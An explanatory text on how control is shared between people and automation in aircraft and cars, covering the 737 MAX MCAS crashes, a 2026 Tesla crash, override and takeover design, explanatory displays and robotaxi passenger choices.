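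Airbus argues that a hard limit lets pilots use the aircraft's full safe performance. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. The ditching of US Airways flight 1549 in the Hudson River in 2009 supports this. The A320 had lost both engines to a flock of geese, and the NTSB found that the limit let the captain pull the stick fully back just before touchdown without risking a stall. All 155 people aboard survived. However, the NTSB also found that the software had reduced the effect of the captain's last nose-up commands, so the aircraft did not raise its nose as far as it could have.

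Boeing's principle is that the pilot has the final say, because designers can't foresee every emergency. Supporters of soft limits often cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at around five times the force of gravity, which damaged the aircraft but saved it. A limit of 2.5 times the force of gravity might have prevented that recovery, although hard protection might also have kept the crew from losing control.

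A Lufthansa flight in November 2014 is a better argument against hard limits. Two of an Airbus A321's three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, froze in place during the climb. The computers used the two sensors that agreed and rejected the correct one. They calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered the nose against the pilots' commands, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew regained normal control only after switching off some of the equipment that supplied data to the computers.

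Researchers have also disagreed about who should have final authority. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, argued that the pilot should remain in command. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan have argued that a machine should sometimes take authority without a person's approval, when the person has too little time to decide.

A hard limit is easiest to defend when exceeding it never helps. Stalling never helps a pilot, but a steeper bank or a harder pull than the designers expected conceivably might. The Lufthansa aircraft was enforcing a limit meant to prevent stalling, but it was acting on false data. Even a well-chosen hard limit therefore needs an off switch that crews know about and can reach quickly.

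### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both aircraft, a system repeatedly pushed the nose down, and most pilots had never heard of this system before the first crash.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's official account of the Lion Air crash, explains how this system, called MCAS, worked. Boeing added it to reduce the nose's tendency to rise at a high angle of attack. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call this adjustment *trim*.

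The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but on any one flight MCAS used only one of them. At one point in the Lion Air flight, the left sensor, which MCAS was using, read 18 degrees nose up while the right one read 3 degrees nose down.

The pilots had several ways to interfere with MCAS, though not all of them worked as a pilot would expect.

| What a pilot could do | What happened |
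|---|---|
| Pull the control column back | This normally blocked nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled the block while MCAS was active |
| Press the trim switches on the control wheel | MCAS stopped, then started again after five seconds if the sensor still showed a high angle |
| Extend the flaps | MCAS stayed off until the flaps were fully retracted |
| Use the cutout switches between the seats | The trim motor lost power, and the pilots had to trim by turning a wheel by hand |

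The Lion Air crew seem to have used the flaps without realising their effect on MCAS. The first long nose-down command came just as the flaps finished retracting, less than two minutes after takeoff. The captain had them extended again, and for nearly three minutes the automatic trim either moved slowly or lasted only a second or two. The crew then retracted the flaps, without discussing it on the voice recording, and MCAS resumed at once.

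Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times, and the crew trimmed it up again each time. In one cycle, MCAS moved the trim from 6.19 to 4.67 units in six seconds, where a lower number means more nose down. The captain then held his switch for eight seconds in total, which brought it back to 6.27. The two speeds were therefore about

(6.19 − 4.67) / 6 ≈ 0.25 units per second for MCAS

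(6.27 − 4.67) / 8 = 0.20 units per second for the captain

At these speeds, a pilot had to trim for about 1.25 seconds to cancel each second of MCAS.

While the captain did this, the first officer looked for and then read a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was a sensible choice given what the cockpit displays showed. The captain's control column had been shaking since takeoff to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit were giving different speeds and altitudes. Boeing had intended another alert to show when the angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had discovered the error in 2017 and decided that it didn't affect safety.

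The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The report's timeline lists no briefing about the trim. The table shows the next four cycles, which took less than a minute.

| MCAS trimmed nose down | First officer trimmed nose up | Last recorded trim | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units | – |
| 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 units | 65 pounds (29 kg) |
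| 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds (37 kg) |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds (42 kg) |

The first officer would have needed to trim nose-up for about 29 seconds to cancel 23 seconds of nose-down trim from MCAS, but he trimmed for 10. He was pulling hard on the column instead, as most people would when an aircraft's nose is dropping. By the end, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

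In principle, the pilots had authority over MCAS throughout, because their switches overrode it and they could cut its power. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they used the cutout switches and landed safely. The switches could stop MCAS, but a crew first had to work out that the trim was the problem.

The Ethiopian pilots had more information because, after the first crash, regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for countering unwanted trim, but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The left sensor failed immediately after takeoff and triggered MCAS, Ethiopia's transport minister said in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022).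 The crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators disagree about the crew's role in the crash. Ethiopia's final report, as summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, identifies the repeated MCAS commands and the false sensor data as the probable cause. According to AIN (2022), the NTSB objected that the aircraft would have remained controllable if the crew had reduced thrust and properly used the electric trim switches.

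A design that depends on pilots doing several things correctly within seconds needs evidence that ordinary crews will do them. Here two crews out of three did not, though the NTSB may well be right about what they could have done. Malaysiakini quotes the Indonesian investigators' related conclusion that MCAS's design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control".

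Boeing's changes covered all three decisions about authority. MCAS can now start only if both sensors agree. It no longer repeats its command in response to a false reading, so pilots don't have to keep overriding it. Boeing announced in 2019 that it had also limited the size of MCAS's commands so that pilots can overcome them by pulling the control column. The US aviation regulator approved the redesign in November 2020 and required pilots to train for it in a simulator.

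MCAS has to stay off when its two sensors disagree, because two readings alone aren't enough to tell which is wrong. The aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, so this is acceptable. Losing a protection that pilots have come to rely on would be harder to accept, as the Air France crew may have found when they lost theirs along with their airspeed readings.

### When a car brakes by itself

Automatic emergency braking has to start without the driver's permission, because asking would use up the time it is meant to save. Wen and colleagues' braking experiment suggests that drivers may not mind this when they want to brake too. Deciding who should have control is harder when the driver has a reason not to brake, such as a false alarm with a lorry close behind.

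UN rules for emergency braking in cars require a way for the driver to interrupt it. The driver can do so with any positive action that indicates awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. This makes the car's protection soft, meaning that the driver can override it. Treating that action as an override assumes that the driver meant to press the accelerator, but a driver who mistakes it for the brake will do the same thing.

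Designers can reduce this risk by having the system use more than one signal. A driver who accelerates while steering round an obstacle probably has a plan, but one who presses the accelerator to the floor while heading straight for a wall probably doesn't. Some cars already limit acceleration when the driver presses the pedal this hard from a standstill with an obstacle just ahead.

### Overrides that do more or less than the driver meant

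Drivers can take back control by braking, accelerating or steering, but each may switch off a different part of the automation. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* explains that pressing the accelerator in a Tesla on Autopilot overrode the car's control of speed but left automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warnings on. But in the Ford, Nissan, Tesla and General Motors systems that Mueller and colleagues studied, even light braking cancelled everything.

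A partial override is useful when the automation is steering well but driving too slowly. However, it leaves neither the driver nor the car responsible for the whole manoeuvre. A driver who accelerates into a bend may assume the car will still slow down for it, while the car's software treats pressing the accelerator as an instruction not to slow down.

Drivers also take control by accident. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of how drivers understand semi-autonomous cars, one participant explained that the car needs some pressure on the wheel to detect the driver. But a driver who flinches and grabs the wheel takes over the steering. The force required for an override is therefore a compromise, because a low threshold lets a startled driver switch off the automated steering without meaning to, while a high one means that a driver who needs to swerve has to overcome the motor's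 resistance first.

The car can also hand back control at the wrong moment. Another participant described the automation switching itself off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. At Level 2, the driver cannot refuse such a handover, and may be least prepared for it after relying on the car for a while.

At Level 3, the car has to give more notice. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. It also requires a steering threshold to prevent unintended overrides. The driver can't make the car keep driving itself, so a takeover request is a choice between driving and letting the car stop. Designers should test whether drivers understand this, because a driver who thinks the car will keep going has less reason to respond quickly.

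*Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026), a simulator study with 33 participants, examined whether drivers agreed with the car's decisions to hand over control, along with their felt control, trust and perceived danger. Evaluators could also measure agreement, since disagreement could reveal a badly timed request even when the driver takes over in good time.

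### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. The driver, who had been delivering food in Katy, told first responders that the car was on "autopilot", according to KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home* (2026). He reportedly remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen before the crash.

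The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) partly support the driver. He had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it with the accelerator. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and went straight on at a junction where the road ended.

The charging documents give more of the sequence, as KPRC and Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* describe it:

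1. The car slowed almost to a stop, and the driver pressed the accelerator to move it on.
2. The car signalled a left turn and began to steer left.
3. The driver pressed the accelerator again, and the car went straight ahead instead.
4. He held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds, and the car reached 73 miles per hour.
5. He did not brake at any point in the last minute.

Investigators found no stuck pedal or mechanical fault, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter. They say he overrode Full Self-Driving on purpose, and cite searches on his phone from the weeks before the crash about the system being "too timid". Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, thinks he panicked and pressed the wrong pedal.

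The pedal data record what his foot did, so they can't show whether he meant to accelerate. The searches make it plausible that he deliberately hurried the car through the first junction, but they are much weaker evidence that he meant to drive at 73 miles per hour towards a house. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will also press harder when the car fails to slow down.

It is also unclear how much of the automation he had overridden. Electrek says that Full Self-Driving normally keeps steering while the driver presses the accelerator, but Marquette Law School's commentator was not certain that it works like Autopilot in this respect. The NTSB did not state in its preliminary findings whether the software was still steering at the end or whether emergency braking activated. It had not published a probable cause by early December 2026.

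Even if the driver was at fault, a court could hold Tesla partly responsible. The victim's family has sued both the driver and Tesla. In an earlier Florida case, *Benavides*, the driver also had his foot on the accelerator while Autopilot was on. The jury assigned him 67% of the blame and Tesla 33%, in a verdict worth $243 million.

The harder question for designers is whether the car should have followed the driver's input. A hard limit on speed could have prevented this crash, but it would depend on accurate maps and could prevent a driver from accelerating out of danger. A less restrictive design would make the pedal resist, or hold the car near the speed limit until the driver presses again. Neither method would necessarily stop a determined driver, but either might give a confused driver time to notice the mistake. The European Union already requires new cars to have speed assistance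 that drivers can override with the accelerator.

Making the car drive more like its user could also help. Drivers who find the automation too slow may keep a foot over the accelerator to speed it up, which leaves the foot over the wrong pedal if they need to brake in an emergency.

### Questions to ask about any override

An evaluator can ask the design team these questions and then check the answers in a simulator with participants who haven't been told what will go wrong.

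1. **Can one faulty sensor start an intervention?** Feed the system a false reading from each sensor, and then the same false reading from two at once.
2. **What happens after the user refuses?** If the automation tries again, measure how quickly users fall behind while also handling radio calls, alarms or traffic.
3. **Does the instinctive reaction work?** Record what surprised users do first, such as pulling the column, braking or grabbing the wheel, and check that it helps.
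4. **How much force and time does the override need in the worst conditions?** A control that is easy to move at low speed may be too heavy at high speed.
5. **Which functions stay on afterwards?** Ask users who is steering, who is controlling the speed and whether the vehicle will still brake for an obstacle.
6. **Can users override the automation by accident?** Include a startled grab at the wheel and a foot on the wrong pedal.
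7. **Can users stop the automation without knowing its name or how it works?** If they can't, the manual and the training have to cover it before anyone uses the vehicle.
8. **Do the logs show separately who commanded the steering, the speed and the brakes?** Without that, investigators can't tell whether the person they hold responsible was in control.

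## Announcing the system's intentions and leaving decisions to the user

An override lets users correct automation once it has started to act. Designers can also involve users earlier by telling them what the vehicle is about to do or letting them choose what it does, neither of which requires them to steer or fly it themselves.

### Why a preview might restore the sense of agency

According to the comparator model, drivers who are only supervising have no prediction to compare with the car's movement. A message such as "moving to the left lane" could supply one. In the experiment with the helper's hands, people felt some agency over movements they had only heard described in advance, which suggests that such a message can be enough to give drivers some as well.

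*What is new with Artificial Intelligence* adds evidence from people's own actions. In one experiment, before participants pressed a key, a cue flashed too briefly for them to notice. They felt more in control when the cue matched the key they pressed. In a later experiment, a matching cue made a difference only when the key press had an unexpected effect. If previews work similarly, they should help most when the vehicle does something the user would not have expected. But a hidden cue that makes a person's own choice easier is very different from an announcement of a machine's choice.

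Previews may have a limited effect on users' sense of control. Schreiner and colleagues found that felt control depended more on whether people achieved their goal than on whether they had predicted the outcome. For example, a driver who learns three seconds in advance that the car will swing wide in a bend can predict the movement and still not want it.

The most direct test is *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018), which reports two experiments in which people supervised an automated system in an aircraft task. Messages telling them what the system was about to do next improved performance and people's acceptance of the system. According to the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, the messages also increased the sense of control. Bruno Berberian worked on both the experiments and this review, so the review isn't an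 independent check.

The result supports using previews but doesn't show why they work. The review proposes that explanations increase the sense of agency, which makes people accept the system. A simpler account is that people supervise better when they know what to look for, and like a system that makes their job easier. They might then feel more in control as a by-product. Researchers could test this by giving people the same information either just before or just after the system acts. If previews work by supplying a prediction, people who get the information beforehand should feel more in control, even when both groups understand the system equally well.

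Varying information and choice separately would also help. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) describes an obstacle-avoidance task that does this. People either could or could not choose which way to go, and they either did or did not see how confident the system was in its preferred direction. An evaluator could use the same four combinations to test whether a proposed display makes up for a choice the automation has taken away.

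Greater acceptance of the system's decisions is good only if those decisions are right. Evaluators testing a preview should therefore include some wrong decisions, such as a planned climb into the path of another aircraft, and count how often people object in time. A preview that led people to agree with everything would increase acceptance but make their supervision worse.

### Displays and explanations in cars

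In a car, a preview of the system's next action can prevent the driver from mistaking sensible behaviour for a fault. In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine sitting at the wheel of an automated car. In one scenario, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees. One participant who took over complained that 20 km/h was too slow. A message about the school, shown before the car slowed, would have given drivers a reason not to take over, or at least something specific to disagree with.

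Tanevska and colleagues had previously held a workshop in which participants designed their own displays, and two designs emerged. One resembled an ordinary navigation screen and interrupted the driver only in emergencies, while the other showed everything the car was detecting and what it would do next. Each participant in the online study saw one of these designs. The researchers report that the amount of information influenced trust, though they had not yet completed their statistical analysis.

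In their preliminary correlations, participants who trusted the car in the suburban scenario also tended to trust it in a second scenario, on a busy highway (r = 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match). But how much of the driving they left to the car in one scenario was unrelated to how much they left to it in the other (r = −0.002). This suggests that a driver can't sensibly choose one degree of automation for a whole journey, though the measure was crude because participants picked from a list of actions that stood for SAE Levels 0 to 3.

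*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) reviewed earlier studies of automated cars and found that explanations had not always increased trust. Explanations given before the car acted were associated with lower anxiety. In another study, an explanation after a takeover request helped drivers understand the request but did not significantly increase their trust. These results suggest that it is better to give the reason before the manoeuvre, although the studies also differed in other ways.

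Explanations can also reveal that the car has misunderstood something. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people rode in a virtual-reality driving simulator as passengers and could not take control. A voice explained each of the car's actions, either vaguely or in detail, as in "stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". The detailed explanations exposed perception errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus. One version exposed few errors and another exposed many.

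Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when the detailed explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. The level of detail itself had no significant effect on how safe they felt, so learning that the car kept making errors seems to have unsettled them.

An earlier experiment, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), also found no significant difference between vague and detailed explanations in felt safety (p = .872) or anxiety (p = .423), but passengers' wish to take over did differ (p = .037). One passenger who heard the detailed explanations wanted to take control because some decisions, and the reasons for them, did not match what they would have done. As the goal-based account predicts for previews, an explanation can make a disagreement clearer without giving the passenger a way to resolve it.

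Whether designers may hide a car's errors to reassure the people inside depends on what those people have to do. Passengers in a driverless car gain little from hearing that it has confused a van with a bus, as long as it leaves enough room for either, though engineers need that error in their logs. A Level 2 driver has to know when the car is unsure whether something is in the lane. Omeiza and colleagues cite research by Kunze and others in which an animated heartbeat showing the car's uncertainty helped people adjust their trust and made them more aware of the situation. A second display, at the edge of the driver's vision, reduced workload and improved takeovers.

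According to Yekta and Schöning (2024), in *HMI for Autonomous Vehicles*, speech can carry detail but takes a lot of mental effort to process, so it is a poor choice when time is short. Short tones are easier to process but convey less. In the same review, they note that people differ in how much information they want, and that this changes with experience. A first-time user may want to hear about every lane change but find the announcements irritating after a month.

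A reasonable default is to announce only manoeuvres that the user would feel or might question, give the reason in a few words (such as "Slowing for a school"), and offer the rest on request. For a supervising driver, the car should also signal any uncertainty that could require a response, even if the driver has asked for fewer messages. The car still needs a mode display, because drivers who know what it will do next may not know what it will do if they touch the brake.

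### From reins to manoeuvres

Previews leave the decision with the machine. *EMMI* (2022), a paper on trust in automated driving, cites studies in which people trusted automation more when they could overrule it, even if they never did. But drivers who have stopped following the traffic may cause a crash if they suddenly start steering. The paper therefore recommends indirect guidance, in which users influence what the car does without operating the steering or pedals.

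In a 2003 NASA report, Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed the *H-metaphor*, which compares an automated vehicle to a horse. A rider with tight reins directs each movement closely. With loose reins, the rider indicates where to go and lets the horse place its feet and avoid trees. The rider can tighten the reins again at any time and can feel through them what the horse is doing. In a car, tight reins correspond to something like haptic shared control in which the driver contributes strongly, and loose reins correspond to the driver giving occasional directions while the car mostly drives itself.

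The metaphor is helpful because it replaces a switch between manual and automatic with a gradual change. But it is misleading about obstacles, because a horse sees a stationary obstacle and has its own reasons not to run into it, whereas the Ford cars in the BlueCruise crashes did not respond to the vehicles in front of them. A driver should give up control only to the extent that the car can detect and avoid hazards.

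Driving involves decisions at three levels: where to go, which manoeuvre to make next, and how far to turn the wheel or press the pedals. In *manoeuvre-level driving*, the user makes the decisions at the middle level, such as whether to overtake, turn or follow the car ahead, and the automation carries them out. A German research project called Conduct-by-Wire developed this approach, in which drivers select manoeuvres through a special interface instead of steering continuously.

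*Adjustable automation and manoeuvre control in automated driving* compared three ways of driving in a simulator: manually, in an automated car that drivers could not adjust, and in an automated car with a haptic control for starting manoeuvres and adjusting how the car drove. Drivers felt more in control and more responsible with the haptic control. The researchers conclude that such control can benefit both safety and the driver's experience. The safety claim needs other evidence, because a driver can feel responsible and still miss a hazard. Because the haptic control let drivers both start manoeuvres and adjust settings, the study can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

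Manoeuvre control may still be a better way to keep drivers involved than asking them to touch the wheel every 15 seconds, because a driver has to look at the traffic to decide whether to overtake. But on an empty motorway there may be nothing to decide for half an hour, and a driver who requests no manoeuvres will supervise as passively as before.

### Who decides on a lane change

In cars already on sale, drivers command or approve lane changes more often than any other manoeuvre. Designers can divide this decision between the driver and the car in three ways.

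| Arrangement | Who decides first | What happens if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The driver commands a lane change | Driver | The car stays in its lane |
| The car proposes one and waits for approval | Car | The car stays in its lane |
| The car announces one, and the driver can refuse | Car | The car changes lane |

When Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot in 2018, the car suggested lane changes and drivers confirmed them with the indicator stalk. In 2019, Tesla let owners turn off the confirmation. *Consumer Reports* tried the car without confirmation that year and found that it cut in front of other vehicles without leaving enough room. If lane changes require approval, the car stays in its lane when a distracted driver doesn't respond, though a driver may still approve an unsafe one.

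Approving a system's suggestion probably preserves less of the user's sense of agency than giving a command. A driver who repeatedly taps the stalk to accept the car's suggestions is in much the same position as Berberian and colleagues' participants when the machine chose the heading. Frequent requests may also teach drivers to approve without looking. If a car suggests a lane change every time it could save a few seconds, the designer should reduce the number of suggestions before trying to make them more noticeable.

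A command or an approval can also go out of date. Suppose that a driver asks to move left while a car in that lane is 60 metres behind and travelling 30 km/h faster. The driver's car signals for four seconds before it starts to move across. In that time, the other car gains

30 / 3.6 × 4 ≈ 33 metres

and is now only 27 metres behind. The driver made a reasonable decision about a gap that no longer exists. The automation therefore has to check the gap again before moving and be able to wait or cancel. It should also tell the driver which of these it is doing, because a driver who thinks the car has ignored the command may press the button again or grab the wheel.

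### Telling a computer what to do

Users who choose a manoeuvre may not feel that they are performing it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on this question, which used interval estimates to measure the feeling of agency.

In the first, which analyzed data from 35 people, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then called out a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the trials, participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and the voice repeated their choice. In the other half, they pressed the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random. Participants underestimated the interval between their key press and the beep, which suggests binding. On average, they judged the interval between the beep and the voice about right,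 and they overestimated the interval between the voice and the square's movement. Choosing the direction themselves made no detectable difference to these estimates.

The second experiment was closer to giving a car a command. The researchers removed the beep, so the computer's voice responded directly to the key press. They also gave the movement a purpose. A ghost-shaped character moved left or right, and participants won or lost 10 points depending on where it went. The analysis included 47 people.

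| Interval | Average error, adjusted for the interval's length | Different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| From the participant's key press to the computer's voice | −41.9 ms | Yes (p = .006) |
| From the computer's voice to the character's movement | +30.6 ms | No (p = .059) |

Again, choosing the direction did not significantly change these estimates. But it did change how far participants believed they had caused the character to move, which they rated after each block of 18 trials. They mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction and won points, and that they hadn't when the computer had chosen, even if they won.

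Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome, and that they judged themselves the cause of the outcome when their instruction was specific and the outcome meaningful. The role of specific instructions is well supported, but the role of a meaningful outcome is less certain. The researchers did not ask for these judgements in the first experiment, and every outcome in the second won or lost points, so they could not compare judgements of meaningful and meaningless outcomes.

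The time estimates also have weaknesses. The second interval started with the computer's voice, not the participant's action, so it only indirectly tests whether people felt that their key press had moved the character. It also ended with something they saw, whereas the first ended with something they heard. The study had no passive condition. The statistical adjustment for interval length centres the errors around zero overall, so an adjusted error above or below zero mainly shows how one interval compares with the other. The researchers say that the unadjusted errors followed a similar pattern. The data show that people perceived the first interval as relatively shorter, but they are weaker evidence that people felt no agency at all over the outcome.

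The judgements, however, were accurate. People could tell that an arrow key determined where the character went and the space bar didn't.

### What this means for a spoken or one-touch command

Suppose a driver says "left lane" or presses a button with a left arrow. The car plays a tone, signals, waits for a gap and moves across. If the results apply to cars, the driver may feel agency over the tone but much less over the lane change several seconds later. Improving the tone would then strengthen the driver's sense of agency over the tone rather than the lane change. It might even convince drivers that they had done their part and could stop watching, just when they needed to supervise the lane change.

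Designers can further support the driver's judgement of agency by having each command specify what the driver decides. "Move left" and "overtake the lorry" do this, while "drive faster" leaves the car to choose between accelerating, changing lane and taking another road. The car can then state its interpretation before acting, for example "overtaking the white lorry after this car passes", so that the driver knows what it will do and can correct a misunderstanding.

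Speech makes it easier to be specific, but Didion and colleagues cite earlier work in which voice commands weakened the implicit sense of agency compared with other forms of input. A button or stalk is probably better for a lane change, since the driver only has to indicate a direction. Speech suits requests that are too varied for buttons, such as stopping at the second entrance to a hospital.

The researchers recommend adding *friction*, a small, deliberate obstacle that makes people think about an instruction and their responsibility for it. In a car, the best friction would also make the manoeuvre safer. For example, the car could accept a lane-change command only after its camera detected a glance at the mirror. A pop-up asking "Are you sure?" would take the driver's eyes off the road, and most people would soon press "yes" from habit. An emergency stop command should have no friction.

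Friction can encourage people to accept responsibility, but it doesn't give them more control. A driver who asks for a lane change chooses the manoeuvre, but the car chooses when to move and how large a gap to accept. The log should record these decisions separately so that, if the car pulls out in front of a motorcycle, the driver isn't blamed for the car's judgement just because they asked for the lane change.

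### Acting together

Some researchers hope people can share a sense of agency with a machine, as they sometimes do with another person. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs share an intention and may feel that "we did that". Psychologists sometimes call this way of thinking and acting the *we-mode*.

Didion and colleagues describe an experiment in which Obhi and Hall (2011) had pairs of people press buttons to produce a tone. One person started and the other joined in. Only the person who started judged that they had caused the tone, but both showed intentional binding. Obhi and Hall suggested that the pair had formed a shared "we" identity. When they replaced one person with a computer, they did not find the same binding, although participants judged that they had caused the tone when the researchers told them they had.

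People may share agency less readily with a computer because they don't believe it has intentions. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* proposes showing them a system's intentions at two levels, the longer-term goal and the immediate action. A car that needs to leave the motorway could display "exit in 2 km" along with "moving right after this van". The driver could then see why the car is changing lanes, and could object to the lane change or the exit. This is a sensible way to preview the car's actions, whether or not it makes the driver feel that they and the car are acting together.

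Designers shouldn't try to create a sense of control through language alone. If a car announces "we're changing lanes" when the driver had no say, it describes a joint decision that didn't happen. Designers also have reason to avoid presenting the car as a teammate, because the same review cites research in which a robot's presence reduced people's sense of agency even when they had full control.

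### Passengers who never drive

Everyone in Tanevska and colleagues' study could imagine taking over, and one person wrote that they would be happier knowing they could. Robotaxi passengers cannot take over. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used driverless taxis in Chinese cities and took 22 rides themselves.

Surprisingly, passengers named a sense of agency as one of the advantages. They could set the temperature, choose the music and open the windows without asking a driver. Some said the car felt like their own, or that they could talk more freely. On some services, passengers could choose the colour of the light on the roof to recognise their car as it approached.

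This is consistent with the finding that automation reduces felt control, because the passengers were comparing a robotaxi with an ordinary taxi, which they didn't steer either. In the robotaxi, they controlled the cabin and no longer shared it with a stranger who played loud music. Deng and He also use "agency" to include freedom and ownership, which is broader than the experience of causing events, so a passenger can feel free without having any influence over the steering.

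Passengers wanted more say over the journey itself than they had. The table compares the choices they valued with the likely effects on safety.

| Choice | What passengers valued or wanted | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin | Setting the temperature, music and windows | Small, if warnings remain audible |
| Route | Choosing between alternatives | Small, if the car offers only roads it can handle |
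| Stop | Getting in and out nearby, or pausing to buy water or collect a friend | Large, because passengers may step into traffic |
| Driving style | Going faster when late, or more smoothly with an elderly or pregnant passenger | Large for speed and distance to other vehicles, smaller for gentle braking and cornering |

Designers can offer the first two fairly freely. Choosing a route is also a specific instruction whose outcome matters to the passenger, so it may support a judgement of agency better than choosing the colour of a light.

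Letting passengers choose where to stop needs more care. One passenger chose a drop-off point in an app that did not show him the guardrail beside it. The guardrail ran for 200 metres, so he had to walk along the road with cars passing close by. The robotaxi company Pony.ai let passengers drag the stopping point on a map before pick-up. Deng and He found it hard to tell how far the car would actually move, and wondered who would be responsible for a badly chosen spot. A safer design would let passengers choose among several places that the car has already checked, and show them the kerb and the walking route from each.

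Passengers should also be able to choose the car's driving style, within limits. Several passengers found the cars too cautious, and one wanted them to bend traffic rules occasionally to save time. A "hurry" setting could choose a quicker route or accelerate faster from a stop, without exceeding the speed limit or following other cars more closely. A gentler setting would add little risk, as long as emergency braking stays at full strength.

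Cabin controls can't replace a way to stop the car. On one ride, a researcher noticed that the robotaxi was moving abnormally slowly, panicked and wanted to get out. There was no clearly visible emergency button, but the researcher eventually reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong. On other rides, a safety video told passengers to press a button to open the door in an emergency, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. Pony.ai's cars had an SOS button, but it was placed inconspicuously above the front passenger seat.

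A passenger looking for the emergency control for the first time will be frightened, so it should be in the same obvious place in every car, within reach of every seat. Pressing it should make the car stop at the nearest safe place, since braking at once could leave the passenger in a live traffic lane. An immediate announcement, such as "stopping in 80 metres", would show the passenger that the request had worked and discourage them from opening the door too soon.

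For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 16 blind and low-vision people (average age 56). The participants rode in a people carrier whose human driver did not speak to them, to simulate a driverless car. For them, control meant having a part in the larger decisions about the journey, not operating the vehicle. They wanted the car to announce turns but give further details only when asked, so that it did not overload them.

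They also preferred voice to touch. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research that helps explain this: blind passengers had to work hard to memorise what different vibration patterns meant, and adding touch to a voice interface did not significantly improve performance on a navigation task. A car for these passengers should therefore let them use their voice to ask where they are, change the destination and request a stop. The emergency control needs a shape they can recognise by touch, and the car should tell them where the control is before setting off.

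## Checking that users have the control they feel

A confirming tone, a choice of route or a steering wheel that moves under their hands can make users feel more in control of a vehicle. The main objection to designing for this feeling is that designers can produce it without giving users any more influence over the vehicle. The result is *illusory agency*, the feeling of having controlled an outcome that one's actions did not affect.

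### A flash that felt like control

Very little feedback is enough to give people some false sense of control. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), 24 people watched a black circle slide across a screen and pressed a key once to brake it inside a square. The researchers had told them that the computer would stop the circle in some trials whatever they did. It did so in 90 of every 105 trials, at a random point near the square. In half of those 90, the circle flashed white when the participant pressed the key. After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they felt they had stopped the circle themselves.

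In another block of trials, the flashes came at random moments. A second experiment, with 24 new people, compared the flashing circle with a white square that appeared just above it.

| What happened on the screen | Felt control without it | Felt control with it | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle flashed at the key press (first experiment) | 5.82 | 6.08 | Yes, higher |
| Circle flashed at random | 5.91 | 5.54 | Yes, lower |
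| Circle flashed at the key press (second experiment) | 5.07 | 5.51 | Yes, higher |
| White square appeared at the key press | 4.97 | 5.16 | No |

The flash did not affect braking. In the first experiment, the circle flashed only in trials that participants did not control, so a flash meant that the key had not stopped the circle. The flash was not linked to better results either, since the circle stopped about 125 pixels from the centre of the square with or without it.

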